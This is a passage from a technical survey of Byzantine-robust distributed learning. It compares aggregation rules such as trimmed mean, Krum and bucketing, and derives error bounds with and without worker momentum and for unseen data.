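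Allouah and colleagues nevertheless found that NNM substantially improved the trimmed mean in training. They suggest an average-case analysis might explain this. The lower bound rules out a worst-case explanation based on κ*. NNM takes on the order of dn² operations, about the same as Krum.

### Bucketing

Bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed before NNM, shuffles the vectors, divides them into groups of s, and sends the average of each group to the aggregation rule. It takes only about dn operations and leaves the rule fewer vectors to process.

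Averaging reduces the honest variance in expectation over the shuffles, but not in every shuffle. With honest values of 0, 0, 2 and 2 and s = 2, pairing each 0 with a 2 gives two averages of 1 and removes all the variance. A third of shuffles pair equal values instead, which gives averages of 0 and 2 and leaves the variance unchanged.

The weakness of bucketing is that one Byzantine vector can corrupt a whole bucket. If all f land in different buckets, the Byzantine share rises by a factor of s, so a worst-case guarantee requires s to be at most n/(2f). With 17 workers and f = 4, the largest permissible s is 2, which gives nine buckets. In about two-thirds of shuffles, the four Byzantine vectors land in different buckets, which raises the Byzantine share from 24% to 44%. The floor for nine vectors with f = 4 is 4, nine times the floor for the original 17, while pairing reduces the honest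 variance by only half, or slightly more, on average. The trimmed mean also loses its advantage, because dropping four values from each end of nine leaves only the median.

### Comparing the rules

The table gives the bounds on κ* for n = 17 and f = 4. The "sharper" column contains the bounds derived above, and C(n, f) is the number of ways to leave out f of the n vectors.

| Rule | κ* at least | Published upper bound | Sharper upper bound | Order of cost |
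|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.44 | 3.9 | 0.44 | dn log n |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.6 | 8.3 | 1.6 | dn |
| Geometric median | 1.6 | 8.3 | – | dn per iteration |
| Krum | 1.6 | 8.4 | – | dn² |
| MultiKrum, m = 13 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 3.5 | dn² |
| MeanwO | 1.8 | 3.9 | – | dn² |
| CenterwO | 1.8 | 21.8 | – | dn² |
| MDA | 2.1 | – | 9.8 | dn² + C(n, f)n² |
| SMEA | 1.8 | 2.6 | – | C(n, f)d³ |
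| NNM, then trimmed mean | 1.8 | 11.9 | 3.6 | dn² |
| NNM, then Krum | 1.8 | 23.8 | 23.2 | dn² |

The trimmed mean, MultiKrum with m = n − f, MeanwO, SMEA, and NNM followed by any rule whose κ stays bounded all have coefficients of order f/n when f/n is clearly below one half. Krum and both medians have a κ* of about 1 or more even when f/n is tiny. The coefficients of MDA and CenterwO grow with the number of workers for fixed f/n.

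The trimmed mean is the natural choice for a guarantee that uses the total variance, because it has the lowest possible κ* and takes little computation. Replacing its published coefficient with the exact one also lowers the part of ρ proportional to κ, without changing the training.

The choice is less clear under the spectral definition, which suits vectors that carry independent noise in every coordinate. Converting the trimmed mean's coefficient to this definition can multiply it by up to n − f − 1, which gives a bound of 5.3 for 17 workers, compared with 2.6 for SMEA. With 170 workers and f = 40, the trimmed mean's bound rises to 57 while SMEA's stays at 2.6, but SMEA's search over every group of workers is infeasible at that size. A faster relative such as CAF is useful in this case.

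The geometric and coordinate-wise medians don't require f, which is an advantage when it is unknown. If there are thousands of workers, the dn² time needed to compute all the pairwise distances may rule out Krum, MultiKrum, MeanwO and NNM.

Experiments can help choose between rules with similar coefficients, but the ranking depends on the attack. Yi and colleagues distinguish a "sneak" attack, in which Byzantine vectors lie among the honest ones, from a "siege", in which they lie outside. The server may receive the same vectors in both cases. For example, if five workers report 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, the plain average is 0.2. The honest average is 0 if the 1 is Byzantine, and 0.25 if one of the zeros is Byzantine. The plain average lies between these two values, so any output closer to one is farther from the other, and no rule can beat plain averaging in both cases.

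Yi and colleagues get around this by having the workers vote between two updates. The server computes one from the vectors inside the tightest cluster of n − f, and the other from those outside the tightest cluster of f. Each worker tests both resulting models on a fresh minibatch and votes for the one with the lower loss. The server offers only two candidates because with three or more, the honest votes could split and let the Byzantine workers decide. Yi and colleagues leave a theoretical guarantee for this voting scheme to future work, and MeanwO's κ does not provide one because the vote may select the other update.

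## Deriving ρ from the rule's coefficient

A rule's κ bounds the error of a single aggregation, and ρ must account for that error in every round of training. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues derive ρ from κ for workers that send full gradients. The proof uses only smoothness, the PL inequality, and the definitions of κ, G and B.

### The proof for full gradients

Let g = ∇ℒ(θₜ) be the average honest gradient in round t, R the output of the aggregation rule, and Eₜ = ℒ(θₜ) − ℒ* the excess loss. With learning rate 1/L, the server moves to θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − R/L. Smoothness then gives

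Eₜ₊₁ ≤ Eₜ − (1/L)⟨g, R⟩ + ‖R‖²/(2L)

Since ‖R − g‖² = ‖R‖² − 2⟨g, R⟩ + ‖g‖², this is the same as

Eₜ₊₁ ≤ Eₜ − ‖g‖²/(2L) + ‖R − g‖²/(2L)

The middle term is the drop in loss from an exact gradient step, and the last term is the most that the aggregation error can add. If the rule is (f, κ)-robust, ‖R − g‖² is at most κ times the variance of the honest gradients, and therefore at most κ(G² + B²‖g‖²). Substituting this gives

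Eₜ₊₁ ≤ Eₜ − (1 − κB²)‖g‖²/(2L) + κG²/(2L)

Now suppose that κB² < 1, so that a larger gradient still means a larger drop. The PL inequality, ‖g‖² ≥ 2μEₜ, turns the bound into a recursion:

Eₜ₊₁ ≤ qEₜ + κG²/(2L), where q = 1 − (μ/L)(1 − κB²)

Each round shrinks the old excess by the factor q and adds the same constant. Over many rounds, the added constants sum to at most κG²/(2L) · (1 + q + q² + …) = κG²/(2L(1 − q)). Since q is at most exp(−(μ/L)(1 − κB²)), the excess after T rounds is at most

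ρ = κG²/(2μ(1 − κB²)) + exp(−(μ/L)(1 − κB²)T) · E₀

The first term is the lasting error, which further training does not remove from the bound. The second term depends on the starting model and decays exponentially. The proof does not depend on which n − f workers are honest or what the others send, and with a deterministic rule the bound holds in every run.

If κB² is 1 or more, the permitted aggregation error can be as large as the honest gradient. The rule could then return zero far from the minimum, and training would stop there.

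A learning rate γ below 1/L gives the same lasting error, because it scales the shrinkage per round and the added constant by the same factor. The server therefore needs only an upper bound on L, and a smaller learning rate slows training without improving the guarantee. Gaucher and colleagues reach a similar bound by treating R as an inexact gradient with an absolute error of κG² and a relative error of κB², though the general theorem they apply gives twice the lasting error.

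### Without the PL inequality

For a general smooth loss, the proof stops one step earlier. Adding up the inequality before the PL step over T rounds gives

(1/T) · Σ ‖∇ℒ(θₜ)‖² ≤ κG²/(1 − κB²) + 2LE₀/((1 − κB²)T)

This bounds the average squared gradient norm, so at least one of the T models meets the bound. The server cannot identify that model because it has no access to the honest gradient. If it returns the model from a randomly chosen round, the bound holds in expectation. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues instead return the model whose aggregate R had the smallest norm. This gives a bound that holds in every run, 4κG² + 4LE₀/T when B = 0, but the term that does not shrink as T grows is four times as large as in the bound for a random round.

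### An example with 20 workers

Suppose n = 20, f = 2, G² = 1, B² = 0.25, μ = 0.5 and L = 5, and the server uses the trimmed mean. The published coefficient is 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² = 0.84, which *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) still quotes. Then κB² is 0.21 and the lasting error is

0.84/(2 × 0.5 × 0.79) = 1.07

Each round multiplies the initial excess by at most exp(−0.079), so 88 rounds reduce it at least a thousandfold. If training starts with an excess of 100, the guarantee after 88 rounds is ρ = 1.17.

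The table compares this coefficient with others for the same problem. The Huber rule, which Gaucher and colleagues analyse, starts from an estimate of the average and improves it in several passes. In each pass, the server subtracts the estimate from each of the n vectors, shortens the longest differences to the length of the 2f-th longest, and adds the sum of the resulting differences, divided by n − f, to the estimate. The rule's coefficient approaches 2f/(n − 3f) as the number of passes grows.

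| Rule and source of κ | κ | Lasting error | Rounds for a thousandfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum, bound from Bareilles and colleagues | 6.56 | No guarantee | – |
| MultiKrum with m = 18, bound from Bareilles and colleagues | 2.62 | 7.57 | 200 |
| Trimmed mean, published bound | 0.84 | 1.07 | 88 |
| Huber rule, limit after many passes | 0.29 | 0.31 | 75 |
| Trimmed mean, exact κ* | 0.125 | 0.129 | 72 |

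Gaucher and colleagues describe the Huber coefficient as the tightest they know of. They note that κ is below 1 for their rule when n > 5f, and say the trimmed mean requires about n > 25f. But the published trimmed-mean formula gives κ < 1 when n is above about 8.9f, and the exact coefficient, f/(n − 2f), is below 1 when n > 3f.

### Where the gap to the lower limit comes from

For these values, a lasting error of 1.07 is 33 times the published lower limit on ρ, which is 0.032. Replacing the published κ with the exact one removes a factor of 8.3, and the remaining factor of four comes from the lower limit.

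Lowering 1.07 would require a smaller κ or some other fact about the rule, not just a better proof. Ruan and colleagues show this with two honest workers, no attacker, and an artificial rule that always errs in the same direction by as much as κ allows. For B = 0, let the losses be μθ²/2 + Gθ and μθ²/2 − Gθ. Their average is lowest at θ = 0, and the variance of the gradients is G² everywhere. The rule returns the average gradient minus √κ · G, so training settles where μθ = √κ · G. The excess loss there is κG²/(2μ), which equals the lasting error in the theorem.

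For B > 0, Ruan and colleagues match the theorem up to a constant by giving the two workers curvatures μ + δ and μ − δ and gradients ε and −ε at zero. Choosing δ = √κ · B²μ and ε = G√(1 − κB²) makes the match exact. The derivation of ρ from κ is therefore tight, and any slack in the lasting error comes from κ or from the assumptions about the losses.

### The remaining factor of four

In the earlier case with reports of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, the best output is the midpoint, which gives an excess loss of 1/128. An (f, κ)-robust rule has to return 0, which gives an excess loss of 1/32 if the 1 is honest. The rule's worst-case excess loss on this input is therefore four times the lowest achievable.

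This does not make its guarantee four times too large, because the symmetric attack rules out any ρ below 1/32 on the same class of losses, even for an algorithm that chooses the midpoint here.

In the 20-worker example, the same attack raises the lower limit from 0.032 to 0.129, which equals the lasting error from the exact coefficient.

### The optimal error and the optimal breakdown point

If a rule has κ = c · f/(n − 2f) for some constant c, the condition κB² < 1 becomes

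f/n < 1/(2 + cB²)

Only c = 1 gives the optimal breakdown point, 1/(2 + B²). A larger c lowers the breakdown point, but the error is still of the optimal order when f/n is well below it. In 2023, Allouah and colleagues knew of no rule with c = 1. They used NNM, whose coefficient has the right order, and concluded that robust gradient descent reaches the optimal error but with a suboptimal breakdown point.

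Later work did not close this gap. With m = n − f and n > 3f, both MultiKrum and NNM followed by any rule with a finite κ have c ≥ 4. For either, the theorem cannot allow more than f/n = 1/(2 + 4B²), which is 1/6 for B = 1 instead of 1/3. The Huber rule's coefficient requires f/n < 1/(3 + 2B²), so even for B = 0, fewer than a third of the workers can be Byzantine.

But the trimmed mean has c = 1, by the exact calculation in the previous section. Putting κ = f/(n − 2f) into the theorem gives a lasting error of

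(1/2μ) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

for every f/n below 1/(2 + B²). This is the lower limit from the symmetric attack, including the constant. Gradient descent with the trimmed mean therefore attains both the optimal error and the optimal breakdown point on this class of losses, and only the loose constant in its published coefficient had concealed this.

In the 20-worker example, the published coefficient covers at most four Byzantine workers, and the lasting error with four is 8. The exact coefficient gives a lasting error of 0.36 with four and covers up to eight, where the error is 4. With nine, f/n exceeds the breakdown point of 4/9, so no algorithm has a guarantee.

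### The slowdown factor

The factor 1 − κB² also appears in the exponent, so the number of rounds in the bound is multiplied by 1/(1 − κB²). In the 20-worker example, this raises the 70 rounds needed without aggregation error to 72 with the exact coefficient and 88 with the published one. The number grows without limit near the breakdown point.

An attacker can cause this delay. Suppose three honest workers have the loss θ²/2, a fourth has 5θ²/2, and one worker is Byzantine. The average honest gradient is 2θ, so with a learning rate of 1/2, exact gradient descent reaches the minimum in one round. If the Byzantine worker sends 0, the trimmed mean drops the 0 and the 5θ and returns θ. The model then moves only halfway to the minimum, and the excess loss falls by a factor of four per round. Reducing the excess loss a thousandfold therefore takes five rounds instead of one.

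The theorem gives exactly this rate. Here κ = 1/3 and B² = 3/4, so κB² = 1/4. Since μ = L, q is also 1/4. Because G = 0, the attacker can slow training but cannot cause a lasting error.

Doubling the learning rate would stop this attack but make training vulnerable to another. If the Byzantine worker sends 5θ, the trimmed mean is 7θ/3, and a learning rate of 1 moves the model from θ to −4θ/3, which is farther from the minimum.

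Allouah and colleagues leave open whether every robust algorithm must slow down. The example covers only the trimmed mean with this learning rate. Gaucher and colleagues show that an accelerated method can at least reduce the dependence on L/μ, needing on the order of √(L/μ) rounds instead of L/μ. Its lasting error has the same order as gradient descent's, but it requires κB² to be below roughly √(μ/L), so it tolerates fewer Byzantine workers.

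Their experiments with logistic regression on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, show the same trade-off, with the accelerated method much faster but less robust than robust gradient descent. They also propose a method for servers that have an approximation of the honest loss, such as the loss on a small trusted dataset. This method was faster than robust gradient descent and about as robust, but it required more computation on the server.

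### Heterogeneity only at the minimum

G and B must limit the honest gradients at every θ, which is hard to check. For convex local losses, Allouah and colleagues replace them with V, which here is the variance of the honest gradients at the minimum θ*. They substitute the formulas G² = 2V and B² = 2Lₘₐₓ/μ − 1 from the background section into the theorem. If κ(3Lₘₐₓ/μ − 1) ≤ 1, then 1 − κB² is at least 1/3, and the excess loss after T rounds is at most

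3κV/μ + exp(−μT/(3L)) · E₀

This condition is hard to meet. When Lₘₐₓ/μ = 10, κ can be at most 1/29. For the trimmed mean, even the exact coefficient then requires at least 31 workers for each Byzantine one, and the published coefficient requires at least 177 workers when f = 1.

The more flexible formulas from the section on lower limits, B² = (1 + t)Lₘₐₓ/μ − 1 and G² = (1 + 1/t)V, improve on this. Choosing the t that makes the lasting error smallest gives

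κV/(2μ(√(1 + κ) − √(κLₘₐₓ/μ))²)

whenever κ(Lₘₐₓ/μ − 1) < 1. For the trimmed mean, this condition is f/n < 1/(1 + Lₘₐₓ/μ), which is precisely the barrier for problems with a given Lₘₐₓ/μ. With a ratio of 10, one Byzantine worker now requires 12 workers instead of 31. For n = 20 and f = 1, the lasting error is 0.35V/μ, where the original corollary gives no bound.

Two Byzantine workers out of 20 are still too many for this version. The earlier example allowed them because it assumed B² = 0.25, which means the workers' losses have similar shapes. Gaucher and colleagues give one way to justify such a value. If the Hessians (matrices of second derivatives) of any two honest workers' losses differ by at most Δ in every direction, then B² = 2Δ²/μ² is valid with G² = 2V. For μ = 0.5, a Δ of about 0.18 gives B² = 0.25, even though L is 5.

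Allouah and colleagues compared their corollary's predictions with the actual excess loss in least-squares regression, using 20 honest workers with one data point each and between 1 and 19 Byzantine workers. The predicted and measured errors rose similarly, but once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine, the prediction exceeded the loss before training. They set κ to the largest ratio of squared error to honest variance observed under four attacks. This ratio can only underestimate κ*, so the predicted curve is not a guarantee against other attacks.

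## Guarantees in expectation when gradients are sampled

The bound κG²/(2μ(1 − κB²)) on the lasting error requires every honest worker to compute its gradient on all its data in every round. When workers use minibatches instead, the guarantee holds only in expectation, and the lasting error it allows also grows with the sampling noise unless the workers average their gradients over time.

### The error that sampling leaves behind

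An honest worker now sends gᵢ = ∇ℒᵢ(θ) + ξᵢ. The usual assumptions are that the noise ξᵢ has mean zero given the past, that its expected squared length is at most σ², and that different workers' noise is independent. Averaging over b times as many independent samples divides σ² by b.

The (f, κ) inequality still holds for every draw, but it now refers to the spread of the noisy gradients, which is itself random. Its expected value is at most G² + B²‖∇ℒ(θ)‖² + σ². With a small constant learning rate, the proof for full gradients still works with G² + σ² in place of G², so the lasting error is

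κ(G² + σ²)/(2μ(1 − κB²))

plus a term proportional to the learning rate. In the earlier example with 20 workers, two of them Byzantine, the trimmed mean had a lasting error of 0.129. Noise with σ² = 4 raises this to 0.645.

Ordinary distributed training has no such floor because the honest workers' average noise has mean zero and cancels out over many small steps. The aggregation rule's error can have a nonzero mean, which small steps don't remove. Suppose four honest workers share the loss θ²/2, and each adds +1 or −1 to its gradient with equal probability. A fifth worker is Byzantine and sends 100 in every round. The trimmed mean drops the 100 and the smallest honest value, so on average it returns θ + 7/24 instead of θ. With a decreasing learning rate, training settles at θ = −7/24, where the excess loss is 0.043. With exact gradients, the four honest workers would send the same value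 and the excess loss would go to zero.

More rounds or smaller steps do not remove this error. Averaging the server's outputs over time does not remove it either, because each output already contains the bias of 7/24. The gradients have to be averaged before aggregation. Larger minibatches do this, but computation grows in proportion to the batch size.

### Why the server has to follow individual workers

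*Learning from History*, the 2020 paper that proposed worker momentum, also proves that permutation-invariant algorithms cannot avoid an error of order (f/n)σ². An algorithm is permutation-invariant if shuffling the gradients among the workers, separately in each round, does not change its output. This includes every method that uses only the current round's gradients, since such a method does not link a worker's messages over time. The limit applies even when all honest workers share one loss, as *Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities* (2023) points out.

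Two scenarios show why. In the first, every honest gradient is exactly μθ, and the Byzantine workers sometimes send μθ − s. In the second, the Byzantine workers send μθ, but each honest worker's sampled gradient is μθ − s with probability p and μθ otherwise. The minimum is 0 in the first scenario and ps/μ in the second. If p is somewhat below f/(n − f), the Byzantine workers in the first scenario can produce the same random number of outliers per round as the honest workers in the second. An algorithm that ignores who sent what cannot tell the two apart. Since σ² = p(1 − p)s², its excess loss is at least

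(σ²/8μ) · p/(1 − p)

in one of them. The number of outliers in the second scenario must almost never exceed f, so the argument needs enough workers. The published theorem requires f to be at least 4(1 + log t) for t rounds.

A server that tracks each worker over time can distinguish the two scenarios, because the same few workers send all the outliers in the first, while every worker sends some in the second. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) notes that the theorem does not mean memoryless algorithms fail on every problem.

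### Worker momentum

With momentum, each honest worker sends a running average of its own gradients:

mᵢ ← βmᵢ + (1 − β)gᵢ

where β lies between 0 and 1. A gradient from k rounds ago has weight (1 − β)βᵏ, so after many rounds the variance of the noise in mᵢ is at most σ²(1 − β)/(1 + β). For β = 0.9 this is σ²/19, and for β = 0.99 it is σ²/199. In the example with four identical honest workers, β = 0.9 lowers the excess loss from 0.043 to about 0.003.

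Momentum does not reduce the real differences between workers. If two workers' gradients always differ by 2, their running averages also differ by 2. The G² part of the error therefore remains.

Momentum includes old gradients computed at old models, so the average honest momentum lags behind the current gradient. Let δₜ be the difference. In each round, the previous δ is multiplied by β, and the change in the gradient since the last round adds to it. By smoothness, that change is at most γL times the length of the server's last update R. If the updates have about the same length, the lag adds up to at most γL/(1 − β) times that length. The learning rate must therefore go to zero along with 1 − β.

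This is also why the Byzantine workers' identities have to stay fixed. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) points out that a Byzantine worker's messages may still reflect its earlier misbehaviour after it turns honest. With β = 0.9, a momentum entry of one million takes about 130 rounds to shrink to 1. Until then, the server has to count that worker towards f.

### The bound for robust momentum

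In 2022, Farhadkhani and colleagues analysed worker momentum for honest workers with the same data distribution. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues extend the analysis to workers with different data, under the simpler assumption B = 0. All honest momenta start at zero. In each round, the honest workers send their updated momenta instead of gradients. The server applies an (f, κ)-robust rule F to the n momenta it receives and takes the step θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − γF(m₁, …, mₙ).

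After T rounds, the server returns one of θ₀, …, θₜ₋₁ with t = T, chosen uniformly at random. With β = √(1 − 24γL) and a learning rate of order 1/√T, the returned model θ̂ satisfies

𝔼‖∇ℒ(θ̂)‖² ≤ 36κG² + 6aσ√E₀/√T + 216LE₀/T + a term of order T^(−3/2)

where E₀ is the initial excess loss and a² = 1728κL + 288L/(n − f). The noise now appears only in terms that vanish as T grows.

The proof tracks 2ℒ(θ) + ‖δ‖²/(8L) instead of the loss alone, because the lag can temporarily raise the loss. With this choice of β, the lag shrinks enough to outweigh its effect on the loss. The change in the tracked quantity each round then consists of a decrease proportional to ‖∇ℒ‖², an increase from the aggregation error, and a small amount of noise.

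The constants are large. The lasting term is 36 times the corresponding term for full gradients, κG². A factor of three comes from splitting the spread of the momenta into three parts. Ruan and colleagues prove a recursion that directly bounds this spread by G² + (1 − β)σ², and using it in the same proof lowers 36 to 12.

The bound also takes many rounds to become useful. With κ = 0.125, G² = 1, σ² = 4, L = 5, E₀ = 100 and 18 honest workers, the 1/√T term needs about 825,000 rounds to fall to 36κG². This round count comes from the proof and does not predict how long training takes.

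### When heterogeneity grows with the gradient

Ruan and colleagues extend the analysis to (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity, both with and without momentum. This is difficult because the workers' disagreement now depends on the gradient, which changes during training, while each momentum combines gradients from many rounds. They add the spread of the momenta to the quantity they track in the proof, so that all the terms refer to the same model.

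The table shows their lasting errors without numerical constants.

| Honest loss | What the bound limits | No momentum | Worker momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Average squared gradient | κ(G² + σ²)/(1 − κB²) | κG²/(1 − κB²) |
| Smooth and PL | Excess loss of the last model | κ(G² + σ²)/(μ(1 − κB²)) | κG²/(μ(1 − κB²)) |

In their bounds, the rest of the error shrinks as 1/√T for smooth losses and as 1/T under PL, with or without momentum. The PL results use a constant learning rate for the first half of training and then decrease it roughly as 1/t. These results bound the excess loss of the last model, so they give ρ directly and the server need not pick a model at random.

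The omitted constants matter. Without momentum, the proof works for any κB² below 1 if the learning rate is small enough. With momentum, it requires κB² < 1/56, and the lasting error under PL is

56κG²/(μ(1 − 56κB²))

For a constant learning rate, Ruan and colleagues note that a different β relaxes the condition to κB² < 1/28. In the 20-worker example, κB² is 0.031 with two Byzantine workers, so the theorem does not apply. With one Byzantine worker, the theorem gives a lasting error of 28, compared with 0.056 for full gradients. By these bounds alone, momentum would help in that case only if σ² were about 500 or more.

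Neither the factor of 56 nor the stricter condition is necessary. Let A be the average of 𝔼‖∇ℒ‖² over the rounds. The server's update differs from the true gradient by the aggregation error plus the lag. On average over the rounds, the squared aggregation error is at most

κ(G² + B²A + (1 − β)σ²)

If 1 − β goes to zero more slowly than γ, the lag becomes negligible compared with the updates. One such choice is 1 − β = T^(−1/4) and γ = T^(−1/2)/L. The noise term vanishes too, so the smoothness argument for full gradients gives, in the limit,

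A ≤ κ(G² + B²A), and therefore A ≤ κG²/(1 − κB²)

for every κB² < 1. Under PL, a model from a random round then has an expected excess loss of at most κG²/(2μ(1 − κB²)), the same as with full gradients. With the trimmed mean, this equals the lower limit from the symmetric attack. Sampling therefore need not increase the lasting error or lower the breakdown point. The price is speed, because the bound approaches its limit more slowly than 1/√T.

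### What the lower bounds show

Ruan and colleagues also prove lower bounds with the construction from the previous section, which has two honest workers, no attacker, and an aggregation rule whose error is as large as κ allows. The construction still works with momentum, because training then amounts to momentum gradient descent on a slightly different loss.

For the noise term, suppose both workers have the loss μθ²/2 and each independently adds +σ or −σ to its gradient with equal probability. When the signs agree, the two gradients are equal and the rule must return their common value. When the signs differ, the spread is σ², and the rule subtracts √κ · σ from the average. The mean error is therefore √κ · σ/2, so training settles where μθ = √κ · σ/2. The excess loss there is κσ²/(8μ), a quarter of the upper bound for small learning rates.

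With B > 0, the workers have curvatures (1 + B)μ and (1 − B)μ, and the excess loss becomes κσ²/(2μ(2 − √κ · B)²). As κB² approaches 1, this lower bound approaches κσ²/(2μ), while the upper bound grows without limit. The lower bound therefore does not match the factor 1/(1 − κB²), although Ruan and colleagues present it as doing so. Two workers are too few, because their noise cancels out of the spread whenever the tosses agree.

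Using many honest workers, half with each curvature, closes the gap. The spread then stays close to B²μ²θ² + σ² in every round, and training settles where

μ²θ² = κ(B²μ²θ² + σ²)

The excess loss is κσ²/(2μ(1 − κB²)), which equals the upper bound for small learning rates, including the constant. The noise term is therefore tight, as claimed, although the published construction does not establish this near the threshold.

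These lower bounds apply only to the worst rule with a given κ. Nobody can prove a smaller lasting error from κ alone, but a particular rule may have a smaller error. In the example with four identical honest workers, the trimmed mean has κ = 1/3 and the bound is 0.167, but the attack caused an excess loss of only 0.043. The (f/n)σ² limit, by contrast, holds for every permutation-invariant algorithm.

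### Experiments with and without momentum

Ruan and colleagues first trained a one-parameter model with 20 honest workers and the same kind of artificial rule. The final error rose with both κ and B², as the theory predicts.

They then trained a small neural network on MNIST with 17 workers, using MultiKrum, the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median. The baseline was momentum training with the plain average of the honest workers. Without attackers, they could vary noise and heterogeneity separately:

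- With very uneven data and minibatches of 64, momentum made almost no difference, and all the robust rules did worse than the baseline.
- With similar data and minibatches of one, training without momentum did much worse than the baseline, while training with momentum came close to it.

Momentum helped when the data were uneven and each minibatch held one example, but a gap to the baseline remained. The same was true when four of the 17 workers were Byzantine, under each of three attacks, and in similar tests with a larger network on CIFAR-10.

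This pattern fits the theory, in which momentum removes the σ² term but not the G² term. But the experiments do not test the theorems' parameter choices. The MNIST experiments fixed β at 0.9, whereas the theory ties it to the learning rate. On CIFAR-10, the momentum method was tried with five values of β at each learning rate and the other method with only one, which may account for part of the momentum method's advantage.

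### Where the randomness comes from

An expected bound can average over several kinds of randomness. Minibatch noise disappears if workers use all their data, but any noise they may add for privacy remains. If the algorithm returns the model from a random round, that choice is a single draw, so a longer run does not average it out. Suppose the squared gradient norm is 100 in the first 50 of 1,000 rounds and 0.1 afterwards. Its expected value at a random round is about 5.1, but a run has a one in twenty chance of returning a model where it is 100. A bound on the last model avoids this problem.

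Randomness inside the aggregation rule also remains when every gradient is exact. Suppose six workers report targets, as in the earlier one-step example. The honest targets are 0, 0, 1, 2 and 2, and the Byzantine worker reports 100. The server uses bucketing with pairs, followed by the median. Depending on the shuffle, the result is 1, 1.5 or 2:

| Result | Probability | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
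| 1 | 2/5 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2/5 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 0.5 |

The expected excess loss is 0.15, but a fifth of the runs end at 0.5 even though no worker sampled anything. The trimmed mean returns 1.25 every time, with an excess loss of 0.031. In longer training with small steps, the effects of the shuffles partly cancel, but a guarantee for every run would still have to cover an unlucky sequence of shuffles.

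Allouah and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10, with two Byzantine workers among 17, by dividing the aggregation error by the spread of the honest momenta in each round. The ratio was lower and steadier with nearest-neighbour mixing, which is deterministic, than with bucketing. On MNIST with four Byzantine workers, results also varied more between runs with bucketing. Under one attack, the accuracy of the coordinate-wise median had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points over five runs with bucketing and 9 with nearest-neighbour mixing. Five runs give only a rough estimate of this variation, some of which may come from differences in the minibatches.

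### Guarantees for a single run

For a single run, Markov's inequality gives only a weak bound. At a failure probability of one in a million, it allows an excess loss of a million times ρ.

Blanchard and colleagues proved a much stronger kind of result in 2017. If the rule satisfies (α, f)-Byzantine resilience throughout training, the gradient converges to zero with probability one. Near a minimum, however, the noise outweighs the gradient, and the rule usually stops meeting that criterion. The result therefore doesn't contradict the (f/n)σ² limit, which applies to their algorithm because it has no memory.

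*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) bounds the excess loss for convex problems and gives an explicit probability that the bound fails, but this probability is over the draw of the training data. The workers use all their data in every round, so the result does not cover minibatches.

In 2023, Allouah and colleagues left open whether worker momentum converges with probability one when each worker has different data. They note that this kind of convergence has been proved for momentum methods without Byzantine workers.

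If the honest loss is μ-strongly convex, a server can make a large excess loss much less likely by training several times. Suppose each run has an expected excess loss of at most ρ. By Markov's inequality, a run's excess loss is above 4ρ with probability at most 1/4. Every other run ends within r = √(8ρ/μ) of the minimum. After k runs, the server finds, for each model, the smallest ball centered on it that contains more than half of the k models. It returns the model with the smallest ball.

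If more than half the runs succeeded, that ball has a radius of at most 2r and contains at least one successful model. The returned model is therefore within 3r of the minimum, and its excess loss is at most 36ρL/μ. The probability that half or more of the runs fail is at most exp(−k/8), which is below one in a million for k = 111. The server does not need to evaluate the honest loss. The runs should be sequential, because an attacker who sees several at once might be able to make them fail together.

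## Extending the guarantee to unseen data

So far, ρ has bounded the excess loss on the honest workers' training data. Statistical resilience concerns unseen data, so it must also account for overfitting. The most detailed analysis is *Generalization under Byzantine & Poisoning Attacks* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025), which they extended in their 2026 paper on stability bounds.

### Splitting the excess loss

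Suppose each honest worker draws m examples independently from its own source, and ℓ(θ; z) is the loss of model θ on example z. As before, ℒ(θ) is the average loss over the honest training examples. Let R(θ) be the expected loss on a fresh example, averaged over the honest workers' sources, and let R* be its lowest value. Then

R(θ̂) − R* = [R(θ̂) − ℒ(θ̂)] + [ℒ(θ̂) − ℒ*] + [ℒ* − R*]

The first bracket is the generalisation error, and the second is the optimisation error, which ρ bounds. The third is at most zero on average over the draw of the training data, as Ye, Sun and Ling (2025) explain in *Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity*. This is because the model that minimises R has an expected training loss of R*, and the lowest training loss ℒ* is never higher than that model's training loss.

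The third bracket can be positive for a particular sample. Suppose each of two honest workers holds one example z, which is 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and the loss is ½(θ − z)². The best model for the population is θ = 1, which gives R* = 4.5. If the workers draw 0 and 10, ℒ* is 12.5, which is above R*. Averaged over all draws, ℒ* is 2.25, which is below R*.

### Uniform stability

A model's loss on its own training examples tends to be too optimistic, because those examples helped to shape it. Uniform stability limits how much any single example can matter. Write A(S) for the model that algorithm A trains on the honest dataset S. The algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if

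𝔼[ℓ(A(S); z) − ℓ(A(S′); z)] ≤ ε

for every example z and any two honest datasets S and S′ that differ in one example. The expectation covers only the algorithm's randomness. Byzantine workers take part in both runs and may react to the difference.

Now take one training example and replace it with a fresh draw before training. The original example is then new to the model, and by stability the model's expected loss on it changes by at most ε. Repeating this for every example shows that the generalisation error, averaged over the draw of S, is at most ε. Therefore

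𝔼[R(θ̂) − R*] ≤ ρ + ε

Boudou and colleagues summarise this by saying that an algorithm with empirical resilience ρ and stability ε has statistical resilience ρ + ε. But their printed definition of statistical resilience averages only over the algorithm's randomness, which makes the statement false. In the example with two workers, let the server return the average of the two examples. Neither worker is Byzantine, and ρ = 0. Changing one example moves the model by 5 and changes the loss on any example by at most 37.5, so ε = 37.5. If both examples are 10, the excess population loss is ½ × 9² = 40.5, which exceeds ρ + ε. This happens in one draw out of 100, and the average excess loss over all draws is only 2.25. The expectation in the guarantee must therefore also be taken over the training sample.

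For a single training set, Boudou and colleagues give a bound that fails with probability at most δ. If no loss exceeds ℓₘₐₓ, the generalisation error is then at most of order

ε ln((n − f)m) ln(1/δ) + ℓₘₐₓ √(ln(1/δ)/((n − f)m))

### The upper bound and its √κ term

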